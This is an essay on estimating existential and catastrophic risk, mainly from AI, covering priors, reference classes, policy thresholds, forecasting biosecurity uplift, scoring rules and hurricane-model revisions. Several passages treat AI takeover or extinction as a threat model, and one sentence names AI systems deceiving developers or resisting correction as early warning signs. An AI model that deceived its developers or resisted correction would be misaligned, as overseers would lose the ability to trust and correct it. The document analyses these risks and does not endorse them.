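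Counting the inventions themselves makes more sense. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff 2023) counted past inventions that might plausibly have seemed to threaten extinction, then used a slightly different prior that gives 1/(2n + 2), where n is the number of inventions counted. From the same historical record, the estimated chance that a threatening invention causes extinction within ten years was 0.5%, 4.5% or 5.9%, depending on how threatening inventions were defined. Working backwards, 0.5% corresponds to about 91 separate inventions, 4.5% to 10 broad categories of invention, and 5.9% to 7 or 8 inventions under a stricter test of what would have seemed dangerous.

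The prior matters as much as the number of harmless draws. Both formulas give a 50% chance of extinction from the first invention, so Freitas-Groff suggests treating the results as something like an upper bound. A forecaster might instead give a 50% chance that the urn contains no black balls, and keep Laplace's prior for the other 50%. After n harmless draws, the chance of a black ball on the next draw is then 1/(n + 2)². That is 0.7% instead of 8.3% after 10 harmless draws, and about 0.01% instead of 1.1% after 91.

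All these calculations assume that new draws resemble old ones. Suppose a forecaster has 91 harmless draws but thinks there is a 1 in 4 chance that advanced AI comes from a different urn, where the risk is 10%. The overall risk is 0.75 × 1.1% + 0.25 × 10%, or 3.3%. Doubling the number of harmless draws lowers it only to 2.9%. Most of the estimate comes from the judgement that AI may be different, which the forecaster can't test by counting earlier inventions.

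The urn model works better for ordinary hazards because the record includes both technologies that raised the disaster rate and technologies that did not. For the hypothetical region, the forecaster needed a prior probability that the new cause had raised the disaster rate. If ten other places had adopted comparable technologies and three had seen their rates rise, Laplace's rule would give (3 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 0.33. With that prior, the region's estimated rate after its one recent disaster is 0.062 a year, close to the 0.059 given by the earlier prior of 0.3.

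An invention may also be dangerous long after its first use. Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945 without causing extinction, but they still could, so it is too early to count them among the inventions that do not cause it.

### Risks that continue and risks taken once

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as the risk of an asteroid strike, accumulates for as long as people remain vulnerable to it. A step risk comes from a one-time transition. The paper treats the creation of the first artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, as a step risk. Afterwards the total risk would probably stop rising, because either the catastrophe would have happened or the AI could prevent later ones.

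A hazard rate describes a state risk well, but it can mislead about a step risk. Suppose the transition to superintelligence carries a one-time risk of 10% and is equally likely to happen in any of the next 50 years. A forecaster could spread the 10% evenly and report 0.2% a year. This causes errors in three situations:

- If 25 years pass without a transition, the yearly figure suggests that only 5% of risk remains. The true figure is still 10%, because nobody has yet taken the risk.
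- If the transition goes safely in year 5, the yearly figure suggests that 9% remains, although the danger has passed.
- If someone extends the yearly figure to 1,000 years, the chance of catastrophe comes out at about 86%, whereas the one-time risk never exceeds 10%.

The distinction also affects decisions about delay. If other hazards carry an existential risk of 0.1% a year, postponing the transition by 20 years adds about 2 percentage points of risk. Delay would then improve humanity's chances only if it cut the transition risk from 10% to less than about 8.2%. This calculation makes the large assumption that a successful transition would end the other hazards.

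AI may not fit either category. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) describes scenarios in which extinction immediately follows an AI taking control, and others in which it comes later. The risk might build up in the background, or the AI might act only after gaining a new ability. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) draws on a related hypothesis by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

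If these accounts are right, a few safe years after the arrival of advanced AI would be only partly reassuring. For example, a 10% total risk might consist of 5% at the transition and 0.1% a year for the next 50 years. Ten years after a safe transition, about 4% would remain. If the danger grew over time, more of the risk would fall in the later years, and the safe decade would be even less reassuring.

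The estimated risk of extinction can be much higher per event than per period of time. In Freitas-Groff's figures for a set of known extinction threats, such as asteroids and biological attacks, the average chance of extinction over 50 years was 0.005%. The average chance each time such an event occurred was 0.12%, more than 20 times as high, because most of these events are rare. Anyone who compares AI with these threats has to decide whether to treat its arrival as a possibility or as an event already under way.

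### A short time of perils

If existential risk stayed at 20% a century, humanity would have an 11% chance of surviving ten centuries and would last about four more centuries on average. It could last much longer if the "time of perils" hypothesis is true. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, describes this as the view that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period. If the risk were 20% a century for two centuries and then dropped to 0.01%, humanity would have a 64% chance of surviving the first two centuries and, if it did, could expect to last about 10,000 more. The hypothesis therefore matters a lot to people who argue that reducing existential risk should come before other causes.

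The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that such a fall is likely. The hypothesis requires the risk to have been moderate for a long time, to have risen recently, and to drop soon to almost nothing and stay there forever. Few quantities in nature behave like this. Without a specific reason to expect the drop, he would give the hypothesis a probability below one in a million, and possibly below one in a billion, so its support would have to come almost entirely from an argument about why the risk will fall.

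One reply is that the alternatives are also strange. A risk of 20% a century cannot have applied throughout human history, since the chance of surviving 2,000 such centuries is effectively zero. Anyone who accepts that the present risk is high must therefore also accept that it rose sharply and recently, which leaves open whether it will stay high or fall again. High risks to individuals are often temporary. A patient with a serious infection usually dies or recovers, and hardly anyone faces a one-in-five chance of death year after year.

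This reply makes one in a billion look much too low, but it doesn't make the hypothesis likely. Existential risk could also rise and fall repeatedly, or drift without any pattern. A single infection is also a poor comparison because people keep inventing new hazards. The hypothesis requires risk to fall soon, by a very large amount and permanently, and each requirement rules out many possible futures.

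Some of the proposed reasons to expect existential risk to fall are stronger than others. Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids, but Ord estimates that nearly all of the risk comes from human activity, and an engineered disease or a hostile AI could reach a colony on Mars. Richer societies might spend more on safety, but that helps less if the danger comes from new technology than if it comes from consumption, as with climate change. The step-risk picture of AI gives a stronger reason, since a superintelligence that people could trust might prevent later disasters, though this assumes that the most dangerous step goes well.

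Future survivors will have better evidence about whether the risk falls, but nobody can use that evidence yet. Suppose someone today gives equal probability to a risk that stays at 20% a century and to one that falls after two centuries. If humanity is still here in ten centuries, the probability that the risk fell will have risen to about 86%.

When the dangerous period starts seems to matter less than when it ends. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, moving the start from 15 years away to next year lowered the estimated benefit of scientific research by about 5% or less. The dispute about later centuries hardly affects an estimate of the risk before 2100, because Thorstad's doubts are about how much humanity would gain by surviving this century, not how likely it is to survive.

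### Reference classes for extinction caused by AI

Freitas-Groff tried to find a starting estimate for the risk of extinction from superhuman AI by collecting several groups of past events that the arrival of such AI might belong to. The resulting probabilities of extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The table shows the 50-year figures for each group.

| Reference class | Lowest to highest estimate | Weighted average | Main weakness |
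|---|---|---|---|
| Species that die out after a more capable one appears | 0–67% | 6.7% | AI may not affect people as a new species affects its rivals |
| Inventions that seemed to threaten extinction | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% | Depends heavily on the prior and on what counts |
| Products with a serious defect | almost 0–59% | 2.3% | Most defects are nothing like a global catastrophe |
| Deaths caused by existing AI systems | 0–0.10% | 0.07% | Very few deaths, and much weaker systems |
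| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0–0.06% | 0.005% | Most of them do not pursue goals |

The comparison with species affects the result most, and its estimate also varies the most. About half of the large animal species that Freitas-Groff considered died out in the millennia after people arrived. If superhuman AI is to people as people were to those animals, the starting estimate is 50%. But people are one of eight living great ape species, and the other seven have caused no known extinctions, so the average for a great ape is about 6%. Averaging over all 450 or so primate species lowers it to 0.1%.

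Dividing by eight or by 450 treats superhuman AI as an average ape or primate. This seems to understate the risk, because the worry is about a system more capable than people, who are already the most capable primates. But the estimates could also be too high, because people design AI, whereas mammoths had no control over how humans evolved. Freitas-Groff leans slightly towards thinking the estimates are too low.

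Across all the reference classes, Freitas-Groff's 50-year averages are about 4% with an ordinary average and 0.03% with a geometric one, so the choice of method changes the result by a factor of about 100. The geometric average is lower because it gives very small estimates more influence. For example, the ordinary average of 50% and 0.1% is 25%, while the geometric average, which multiplies the odds and takes the square root, is 3%.

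The assumed speed of events matters too. A newly evolved species causes few extinctions in its first 50 years, but if computation measures an AI's progress better than time does, an AI might do in 50 years what took people millennia. Freitas-Groff gave the two measures equal weight, which halves the estimates based on humans.

The record of existing AI systems is among the least useful comparisons, though it looks like the most natural one. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend. A trend fitted anyway would probably show a tiny risk of extinction, but only from current technology. Freitas-Groff fitted several curves to such incidents, and none passed a test of fit.

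Freitas-Groff's estimates also depend on the outcome. Estimates of the share of humanity's present resources that AI would come to control run from 5% to 60%, with averages of about 16% to 26%. Existential risk includes a permanent loss of human control as well as extinction, so Freitas-Groff expects it to lie between the two sets of figures. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a single probability is informative only when its time horizon, assumptions and outcome are clear. Two forecasters who give probabilities of 1% and 20% may be answering different questions.

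These reference classes offer little support for a probability above 50%, and a forecaster would have to reject most of them to justify one below 1 in 10,000. Neither limit is firm, because the arguments for high risk concern how advanced AI would differ from everything in the table.

### Whether any such probability is well founded

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, rejects the use of old base rates to estimate existential risk from AI. It argues that animal extinctions and past industrial revolutions are not evidence about whether people can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties. There is also no theory of AI risk to make up for the missing data. For asteroids, astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and physics relates the size of an impact to its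 frequency and damage.

They argue that only guesswork remains, and that a good record on other questions cannot show whose guesses to trust. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives a figure below 1%. Telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. Someone could therefore overstate every very small risk by a factor of a thousand and still have an excellent record.

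Agreement between forecasters does not solve the problem either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers a question from a large survey of AI researchers, and found typical estimates of about 10%. This agreement is striking given how widely human answers differ, but the models learned from much of the same human writing, so their answers amount to far fewer than 241 independent pieces of evidence. They may reflect the numbers people have published more than the actual risk.

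A deeper objection is that even a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power can hardly use a quiet record to distinguish between theories that both predict one, as with rival models of terrorism. Suppose one theory of AI implies eventual extinction and predicts a 98% chance that the next decade passes without a catastrophe, while another implies lasting safety and predicts 99%. After a quiet decade, someone who gave the first theory a probability of 50% should lower it to 49.7%, and someone who gave it 1% should lower it to 0.99%. Both have updated correctly on the same evidence, but they still disagree almost as much as before.

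Every new observation of an asteroid's orbit narrows the range of likely paths for everybody, but people with different theories about AI may disagree even about whether new evidence raises or lowers the risk. If a new model finds many security flaws in widely used software, one person sees a dangerous ability and another sees a tool for fixing the flaws.

An existential catastrophe can be hard to recognise. If civilisation collapsed and had not recovered after 1,000 years, nobody could be sure that the loss was permanent. Forecasters who use different cutoffs for permanence are estimating the probabilities of different events.

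This objection is sound for theories that differ only about the distant future. But many theories also differ on what will happen first, such as whether AI systems will deceive their developers or resist correction, so evidence about AI risk can still settle some questions. The objection is a reason to look for those earlier signs rather than expect years without a catastrophe to settle the matter.

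### Choosing a policy without an agreed number

A government has to decide whether to act even if no estimate is well founded. Refusing to name a probability does not avoid the problem, because every choice fits some probabilities better than others. The decision may need only a threshold, however. Suppose a safeguard costs C and would cut the probability of catastrophe, p, by a fraction f. If the catastrophe would cause a loss L, the safeguard is worth its cost when p × f × L is greater than C, which means that

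p > C/(f × L).

As an illustration, we can assume that a safeguard would cut the risk by a tenth and that each of 8 billion lives is worth $1 million. If we ignore future generations, the total value of those lives, L, is $8,000 trillion.

| Cost of the safeguard | Probability above which it is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1 in 80,000 |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 800 |
| $100 trillion | 1 in 8 |

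Every estimate in Freitas-Groff's range, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, justifies the cheapest safeguard. Only estimates near the top justify the most expensive one, which would cost roughly a year of the world's output. The disagreement about the probability therefore matters mainly for drastic precautions.

Growiec and Prettner reach a similar conclusion with an economic model. In their main results, a planner acting for humanity would pay large amounts to reduce even a low risk of extinction from AI, and might prefer not to develop the most advanced systems if the risk could not be eliminated. The result reverses only if people's wellbeing could grow without limit as they became richer, so that a small chance of enormous wealth could outweigh the danger. Even then, the planner would pay substantially for safety.

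The least reliable number in such calculations is often f, the fraction by which a safeguard would reduce the risk. A forecaster who cannot estimate the chance of extinction probably cannot say whether a particular law would cut it by a tenth, by a thousandth or not at all. If f is a thousandth, the threshold for the $10 billion safeguard rises to 1 in 800. A safeguard could even increase the risk, for example by shifting development to less careful developers.

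If a possible loss is large enough, even a tiny probability of it can also seem to justify almost any action, a problem philosophers call "Pascal's mugging". *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* recommends establishing a lower bound on the probability before acting, and checking whether other neglected dangers have an equal or higher expected loss. Without that comparison, a government could spend its whole budget on the disaster that was described most vividly.

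Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, partly because a democratic government should be able to justify burdensome limits on freedom to the people subject to them. That is a serious objection to basing such limits on one person's 10% risk estimate. But they also say that restrictions would probably increase existential risk, which is a forecast about the same unprecedented event and has no better reference class. If the uncertainty is as deep as they argue, it weakens confident claims that restrictions would be harmful as well as confident claims that they are necessary.

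## Deciding in advance what would change the estimate, and scoring it

People who disagree about a probability may still agree on what would change it. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mainly superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments), put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates the most on average.

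A question that is sure to change the estimate modestly is often more useful than one with a small chance of changing it dramatically. Suppose a sceptic's estimate is 0.12%, and a question is equally likely to be answered yes, which would raise the estimate to 0.16%, or no, which would lower it to 0.08%. Either way, the estimate will move by 0.04 percentage points. A question with a 1% chance of a yes that would raise the estimate tenfold will move it by only about 0.02 points on average, because the answer is nearly always no.

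### Writing down the revision first

A forecaster who decides what evidence means only after seeing it can easily explain it away. Forecasters can reduce this risk by choosing an observable step that would come before a disaster, writing down the hazard rate they will adopt for each possible result, and setting a review date. Disasters themselves are poor triggers for revising the estimate because a real rise in their rate can take decades to detect.

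In the hypothetical region, the estimated rate after the one recent disaster was about 0.06 a year. Suppose inspectors will test the new technology's safety system within two years. The forecaster gives the system a 25% chance of failing the test, which would raise the estimate to 0.12, and a 75% chance of passing, which would lower it to 0.04. The weighted average is 0.25 × 0.12 + 0.75 × 0.04, or 0.06.

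The average of the planned estimates, weighted by the probability of each result, has to equal today's estimate. So if a failed test would raise the estimate, a pass has to lower it. A forecaster who sees a 25% chance of failure, and plans to use 0.12 after a failure but stay at 0.06 after a pass, should already be using 0.075.

### An epidemic risk with conditions attached

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)'s *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) applies this approach to a hazard with almost no loss history. FRI asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They gave one unconditional estimate and others for 13 scenarios in which AI models had reached a specified ability. FRI also asked how safeguards would change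 the risk.

| Condition | Median expert's risk for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with protected AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA | 0.4% |

The experts' unconditional estimate of 0.3% suggests that they gave the virology condition at most a 20% chance of being met. They put the risk at 1.5% if it were met, and 0.2 × 1.5% is 0.3%, so a higher chance would have pushed the unconditional estimate above 0.3% even if there were no risk otherwise. This is only a rough check, because a group's median answers need not be consistent with each other, as one person's should be. But the experts did think the condition was a long way off, and most participants expected AI to meet it only after 2030.

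It had already happened by April 2025. FRI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it matched the top virologists. Taken literally, the experts' figures then implied a fivefold increase in the yearly risk, from one such epidemic in about 330 years to one in 67. It would have taken a long time for the absence of an epidemic to show which rate was right, because the chance of ten years without one is 97% at the lower rate and 86% at the higher one.

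One reason not to adopt the 1.5% automatically is that a conditional forecast is not a causal one, as Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. For example, a party may win an election because the economy is already bad, so a bad economy after its victory doesn't show that its policies caused the damage. Experts who imagined AI passing the virology test by 2026 may have imagined it improving at everything else too. In that case, 1.5% would be too high if AI passed the test but lagged in other skills. The same problem affects the 0.4%, because a world that requires screening probably takes other precautions too.

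In the table, the experts gave a higher risk when AI passed a written test than when it enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, even though the latter seems much closer to a disaster. The direction of the revision is therefore more trustworthy than its exact size.

### A test closer to the harm

A laboratory trial is better evidence of what a novice could do with AI than a written test is. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, and let a randomly chosen group use AI models. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters to predict the results.

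| Group | Median forecast of those completing all three core tasks | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 6.6% |
| Internet and AI models | 27% | 5.2% |

The percentages amount to about five successes in one group and four in the other. The result clearly contradicts the 27% forecast, but with so few successes, the trial is consistent with AI nearly tripling the success rate or cutting it by three-quarters.

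Before the trial ended, the median forecaster put the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their forecasts, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2%. That is a reasonable response to a small trial of the models available in mid-2025, because later models could easily do better.

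Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to estimate the risk given different results from a repeat of the trial with newer models. The median forecast was 0.3% if 5% of the novices with AI succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did. These results are useful triggers because another research team could run the trial and check them. The forecasters expected only 7% to succeed in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 one, so a result of 25% would be surprising and important.

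The 0.3% in this survey is harder to reconcile with the earlier study because AI had already passed the virology test when the survey took place. The panels had different members and the later question covered a slightly broader outcome, so the match does not prove that anyone ignored a planned revision. But it does suggest that forecasters may take a condition less seriously once it has happened than they did when they imagined it.

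*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) extends the method to whole chains of events. It assigns a measurable indicator to each step in a risk model, and experts estimate the step's value at several levels of AI capability. A new test score then determines which of those estimates to use. But a mapping agreed in advance can still be wrong, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes calibrating such estimates against real outcomes as a key unresolved challenge.

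### Scoring a revised rate over 20 regions

A scoring rule gives a forecast a number based on what happened. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) explains that a rule is "proper" if no forecast can do better on average than the true probability. A forecaster then has no reason to exaggerate or hedge. The paper proves that a gambling-style score earthquake researchers had used was improper in general, so it could favour a worse forecast.

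The logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule. If a forecaster gives a disaster probability p, the score is ln p when the disaster happens and ln(1 − p) when it does not. Scores are negative, and those closer to zero are better. To judge a revision, the forecaster should score both the revised and unrevised rates on the same events.

Suppose there are 20 regions, each with a historical disaster risk of 2% a year. Five have adopted a new technology, and a forecaster raises their risk to 10%. Five others have introduced a safeguard, and the forecaster lowers their risk to 1%. The other ten stay at 2%. During the year, one disaster occurs, in a region with the new technology.

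1. The unrevised forecast scores ln 0.02 for the disaster and ln 0.98 for each of the 19 quiet regions, a total of −4.30.
2. The revised forecast scores ln 0.10 for the disaster, or −2.30.
3. It scores ln 0.90 for each of the other four regions with the technology, ln 0.98 for each of the ten unchanged regions and ln 0.99 for each of the five with the safeguard. These add up to −0.67.
4. Its total is −2.98, which is better by 1.32. The exponential of 1.32 is 3.7, so the revised forecast made this outcome 3.7 times as probable.

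Other outcomes would have favoured the old rate.

| Outcome for the year | Unrevised score | Revised score | Better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disaster | −0.40 | −0.78 | Unrevised |
| One, in a region with the technology | −4.30 | −2.98 | Revised |
| One, in an unchanged region | −4.30 | −4.67 | Unrevised |
| One, in a region with the safeguard | −4.30 | −5.37 | Unrevised |

Even if every revised probability is correct, the revised forecast scores better than the old one only in a year when a disaster strikes at least one of the five regions with the technology. The chance of that is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%, so the better forecast will score worse in most years.

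Serafini and colleagues recommend calculating a confidence interval for the average difference in scores and expressing no preference between the forecasts if the interval includes zero. In this example, the revised forecast gains an average of 0.44 a year if it is right, but the difference varies by about 1.15 from year to year, so its expected lead would take about 28 years to reach twice the chance variation. With 200 such regions, it would take less than three years. This assumes that disasters in different regions are independent, so a shared cause would lengthen the wait.

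The choice of score matters more for rare events than for common ones. The Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, is also proper. But if the true probability is 0.1%, a forecast of zero gets a better Brier score on average than any forecast above 0.2%. The log score gives a forecast of zero an infinite penalty if the event happens. This usually makes the log score the better choice for hazards, because a forecaster who calls a disaster impossible can leave people completely unprepared.

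Counting precursors can provide an answer sooner than waiting for disasters. Suppose about 20 serious faults occur for every disaster. The five regions with the technology should then have a total of 2 serious faults a year at the old rate and 10 at the revised rate. If they record 9 in a year, that count is about 650 times as probable at the revised rate as at the old one.

This result assumes that a fault is as likely to lead to a disaster as before. If the new technology causes many small faults and only 1 in 100 leads to a disaster, nine faults imply a disaster rate of 0.018 per region, slightly below the old one. A forecaster should use precursor counts to revise the rate early, then check the link between precursors and disasters as actual disasters accumulate. USGS made a similar check on its 2016 earthquake forecast by comparing the forecast chance of damage with the share of the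 area that shook.

### Too much revision: hurricanes after 2005

American insurers lost more than $80 billion to the hurricanes of 2004 and 2005. Until 2006, the three main modelling firms (RMS, AIR Worldwide and EQECAT) had based their models on more than a century of storms. That year they introduced models that raised expected losses for the next five years by 35–40%.

*Florida insurers rely on dubious storm model* (St. John, 2010) reports that RMS obtained its new hurricane rate from four scientists who met for an afternoon in a Bermuda hotel in October 2005. One of them, Jim Elsner, later said, "We were just winging it." RMS averaged their estimates and raised the rate of major hurricanes striking the United States from 0.63 to 0.90 a year.

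The scientists had a plausible mechanism, because warmer seas produce more Atlantic hurricanes, but insurers pay for the hurricanes that reach land. AIR Worldwide's *A Retrospective on 10 Years of Modeling Hurricane Risk* (2015) reports that unusual sea temperatures explain less than 1% of the variation in American landfalls, which depend much more on the winds that steer the storms. The new models therefore relied on a precursor, sea temperature, that was only weakly linked to losses.

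The RMS model implied at least 11 hurricane landfalls from 2006 to 2010, while the long-term average of 1.7 a year implied 8.5. Four hurricanes made landfall. Under a Poisson process, the chance of four or fewer is 7% at the long-term rate and 1.5% at the RMS rate, and exactly four is about 4.3 times as probable at the long-term rate. A forecaster who gave the two rates equal chances in 2006 should have given the RMS rate a 19% chance by the end of 2010.

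In NU Online News Service (2011), the modelling firms RMS and EQECAT defended their models. RMS replied that its model estimated a long-run average, not the number of landfalls in a particular five years. EQECAT argued that the starting date was critical, since insured losses averaged about $3 billion a year from 2006 but about $15 billion a year from 2004, compared with $12–13 billion in the models. RMS was right that five years are too few to reject a model outright. EQECAT's argument is weaker, because the losses of 2004 and 2005 had prompted the revision and so could not also test it.

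Attempts to measure the bias in an old rate have a similar problem. *Year ahead prediction of US landfalling hurricane numbers* calculated that the 1900–2005 average of 1.72 landfalls a year was too low by 0.56, by assuming that the next year would resemble the previous 11, which had been unusually active. The average from 2006 to 2014 was 0.89, which is much further from the corrected rate of 2.28 than from the old average.

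No major hurricane made landfall in the United States in those nine years. The chance of that was 0.3% even at the old rate of 0.63 a year, and 0.03% at the higher rate of 0.90. AIR called the higher rates an overreaction, but also warned against assuming that the quiet years showed a lower rate. AIR sold a rival model and had issued its own five-year forecast in 2006, so it was not a neutral judge. But its warning was sound. Harvey and Irma both struck the mainland as major hurricanes in 2017.

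By then AIR had made a smaller revision. In 2007 it dropped its five-year forecast and offered, alongside its standard rate, one based on all the warm-ocean years since 1900. Those years gave it far more data than a few recent seasons would have. The new rate raised hurricane counts by only about 10%. Karen Clark, AIR's founder, reviewed all three firms' forecasts in Risk Management (2009) and found that the switch had cut AIR's predicted increase in losses from 40% to 16%.

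RMS had promised to review its rate after every season, but the reviews did not work well. In 2008 a new panel's ranking of 39 climate models lowered the rate of major landfalls from 0.9 to 0.8, removing about a third of the original increase. St. John reports that RMS did not disclose the lower figure to clients until the following April, too late for many reinsurance contracts that year. After the quiet 2009 season, RMS skipped the annual expert review. One participant, Roger Pielke, later ranked the 39 models at random and got nearly the same result as the experts.

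In *United States hurricane landfalls and damages*, Pielke (2009) also asked whether short-term forecasts could beat the historical average. He argued that with so many competing forecasts, some would do better by chance, and that nobody could tell their luck from skill for decades. Publishing the unrevised rate next to the revised one at least shows how much of a premium depends on the revision.

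### Too little revision: forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters of AI progress have mostly made the opposite error. In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, then tried to persuade one another with written arguments. By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how the participants did.

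| AI achievement | Probability given by superforecasters | Probability given by experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On a typical question, the experts gave the actual outcome 2.8 times the probability that the superforecasters did. The ratio for all four outcomes together would be about 65 if they were independent, but they all depended on the same rapid improvement in AI, so they are closer to one event than to four.

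Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be removed from the air, with median forecasts 32 and 60 times the amount captured in 2024. Individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule of predicting no change. This rule did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that did not happen, which is also why an unrevised hazard rate can look accurate for years. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule.

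In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored a later set of forecasts and found the same error. Most forecasters expected AI to complete three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of the year, but it reached 94% by September. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most.

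Todd's explanation applies to any forecaster who suspects a structural break. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Averaging was sensible then, but the faster trend needed more weight as evidence for it accumulated. Todd had made that correction by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate. Other forecasters adjusted more slowly. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September, although formal validation could take several years.

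Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI systems automating AI research and rapidly becoming superintelligent. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised the estimate to about 75%.

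### The pace of AI progress is not a hazard rate

A forecaster can be badly wrong about how fast AI improves and still be right about how much harm it will do. Suppose a sceptic gives superhuman AI a 20% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, for a total risk of 0.2%. A more worried forecaster says 80% and 20%, for a total of 16%. If both learn that superhuman AI will certainly arrive by 2050, the sceptic's estimate should rise fivefold to 1% and the other's should rise to 20%, which still leaves them a factor of 20 apart.

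Consistent with this, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the tournament's 38 questions and beliefs about long-term risks. The superforecasters' errors in predicting AI test results therefore cannot by themselves discredit the low estimates of existential risk, though the finding doesn't show that those estimates were right.

The laboratory trial is a clearer warning against treating test scores as a measure of danger. Forecasters had underestimated how soon AI would match virologists on a written test, but they overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory. Judging by that trial, a forecaster who raised the estimated epidemic risk in proportion to AI's test scores would have raised it too much. Todd likewise notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on economic output or employment by now, even though technical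 progress was much faster than they had predicted.

### What each error costs

The cost of acting on a higher rate too early is often very different from the cost of acting too late. Suppose precautions would waste an amount A if the rate has not risen, and failing to take them would lose an amount B if it has. With p as the probability that the rate has risen, the precautions are worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × A, which means that

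p > A/(A + B).

In the hypothetical region, the forecaster gave the higher rate a 30% probability when the new cause appeared. If B is four times A, the threshold for taking precautions is 20%, and the region should take them before any disaster has happened. A quiet decade would lower the probability to 16%, and the region could then relax them. If A is four times B, the threshold is 80%. One disaster in the decade would raise the probability only to 49%, but two would raise it to 83% and justify the precautions.

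The consequences of a wrong estimate should affect the threshold for action, not the estimated rate. An insurer may have good reason to hold extra capital when it is unsure about hurricanes, but if it raises its estimated hurricane rate out of caution without saying so, nobody can later tell whether the forecast was wrong or deliberately cautious.

The extra caution after 2005 was expensive. St. John estimates that the RMS model left insurers $82 billion short of the capital they needed under a rating agency's test. If investors expected an 8% return, raising that much would have cost about $6.6 billion a year. The predicted increase in average losses was only about $4 billion a year, 40% of a long-term average of $10 billion. That increase did not justify the additional capital, but preventing insurers from failing after an extreme season could have. Florida homeowners bore much of the cost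 through higher premiums and cancelled policies.

For human-caused epidemics, acting earlier seems better on balance. In FRI's 2025 study, safeguards lowered the yearly risk from 1.25% to 0.4% in the scenario where AI helped half of non-experts make influenza virus. With at least 100,000 deaths per epidemic, that reduction would avoid at least 850 expected deaths a year. Even if the safeguards caused only a tenth of it, they would save an average of 85 lives a year, worth $85 million at $1 million per life. Screening orders for synthetic DNA could be worthwhile at that cost long before anyone could confirm the higher rate from epidemics. A government could relax the rules if later trials showed that AI gave novices little help.
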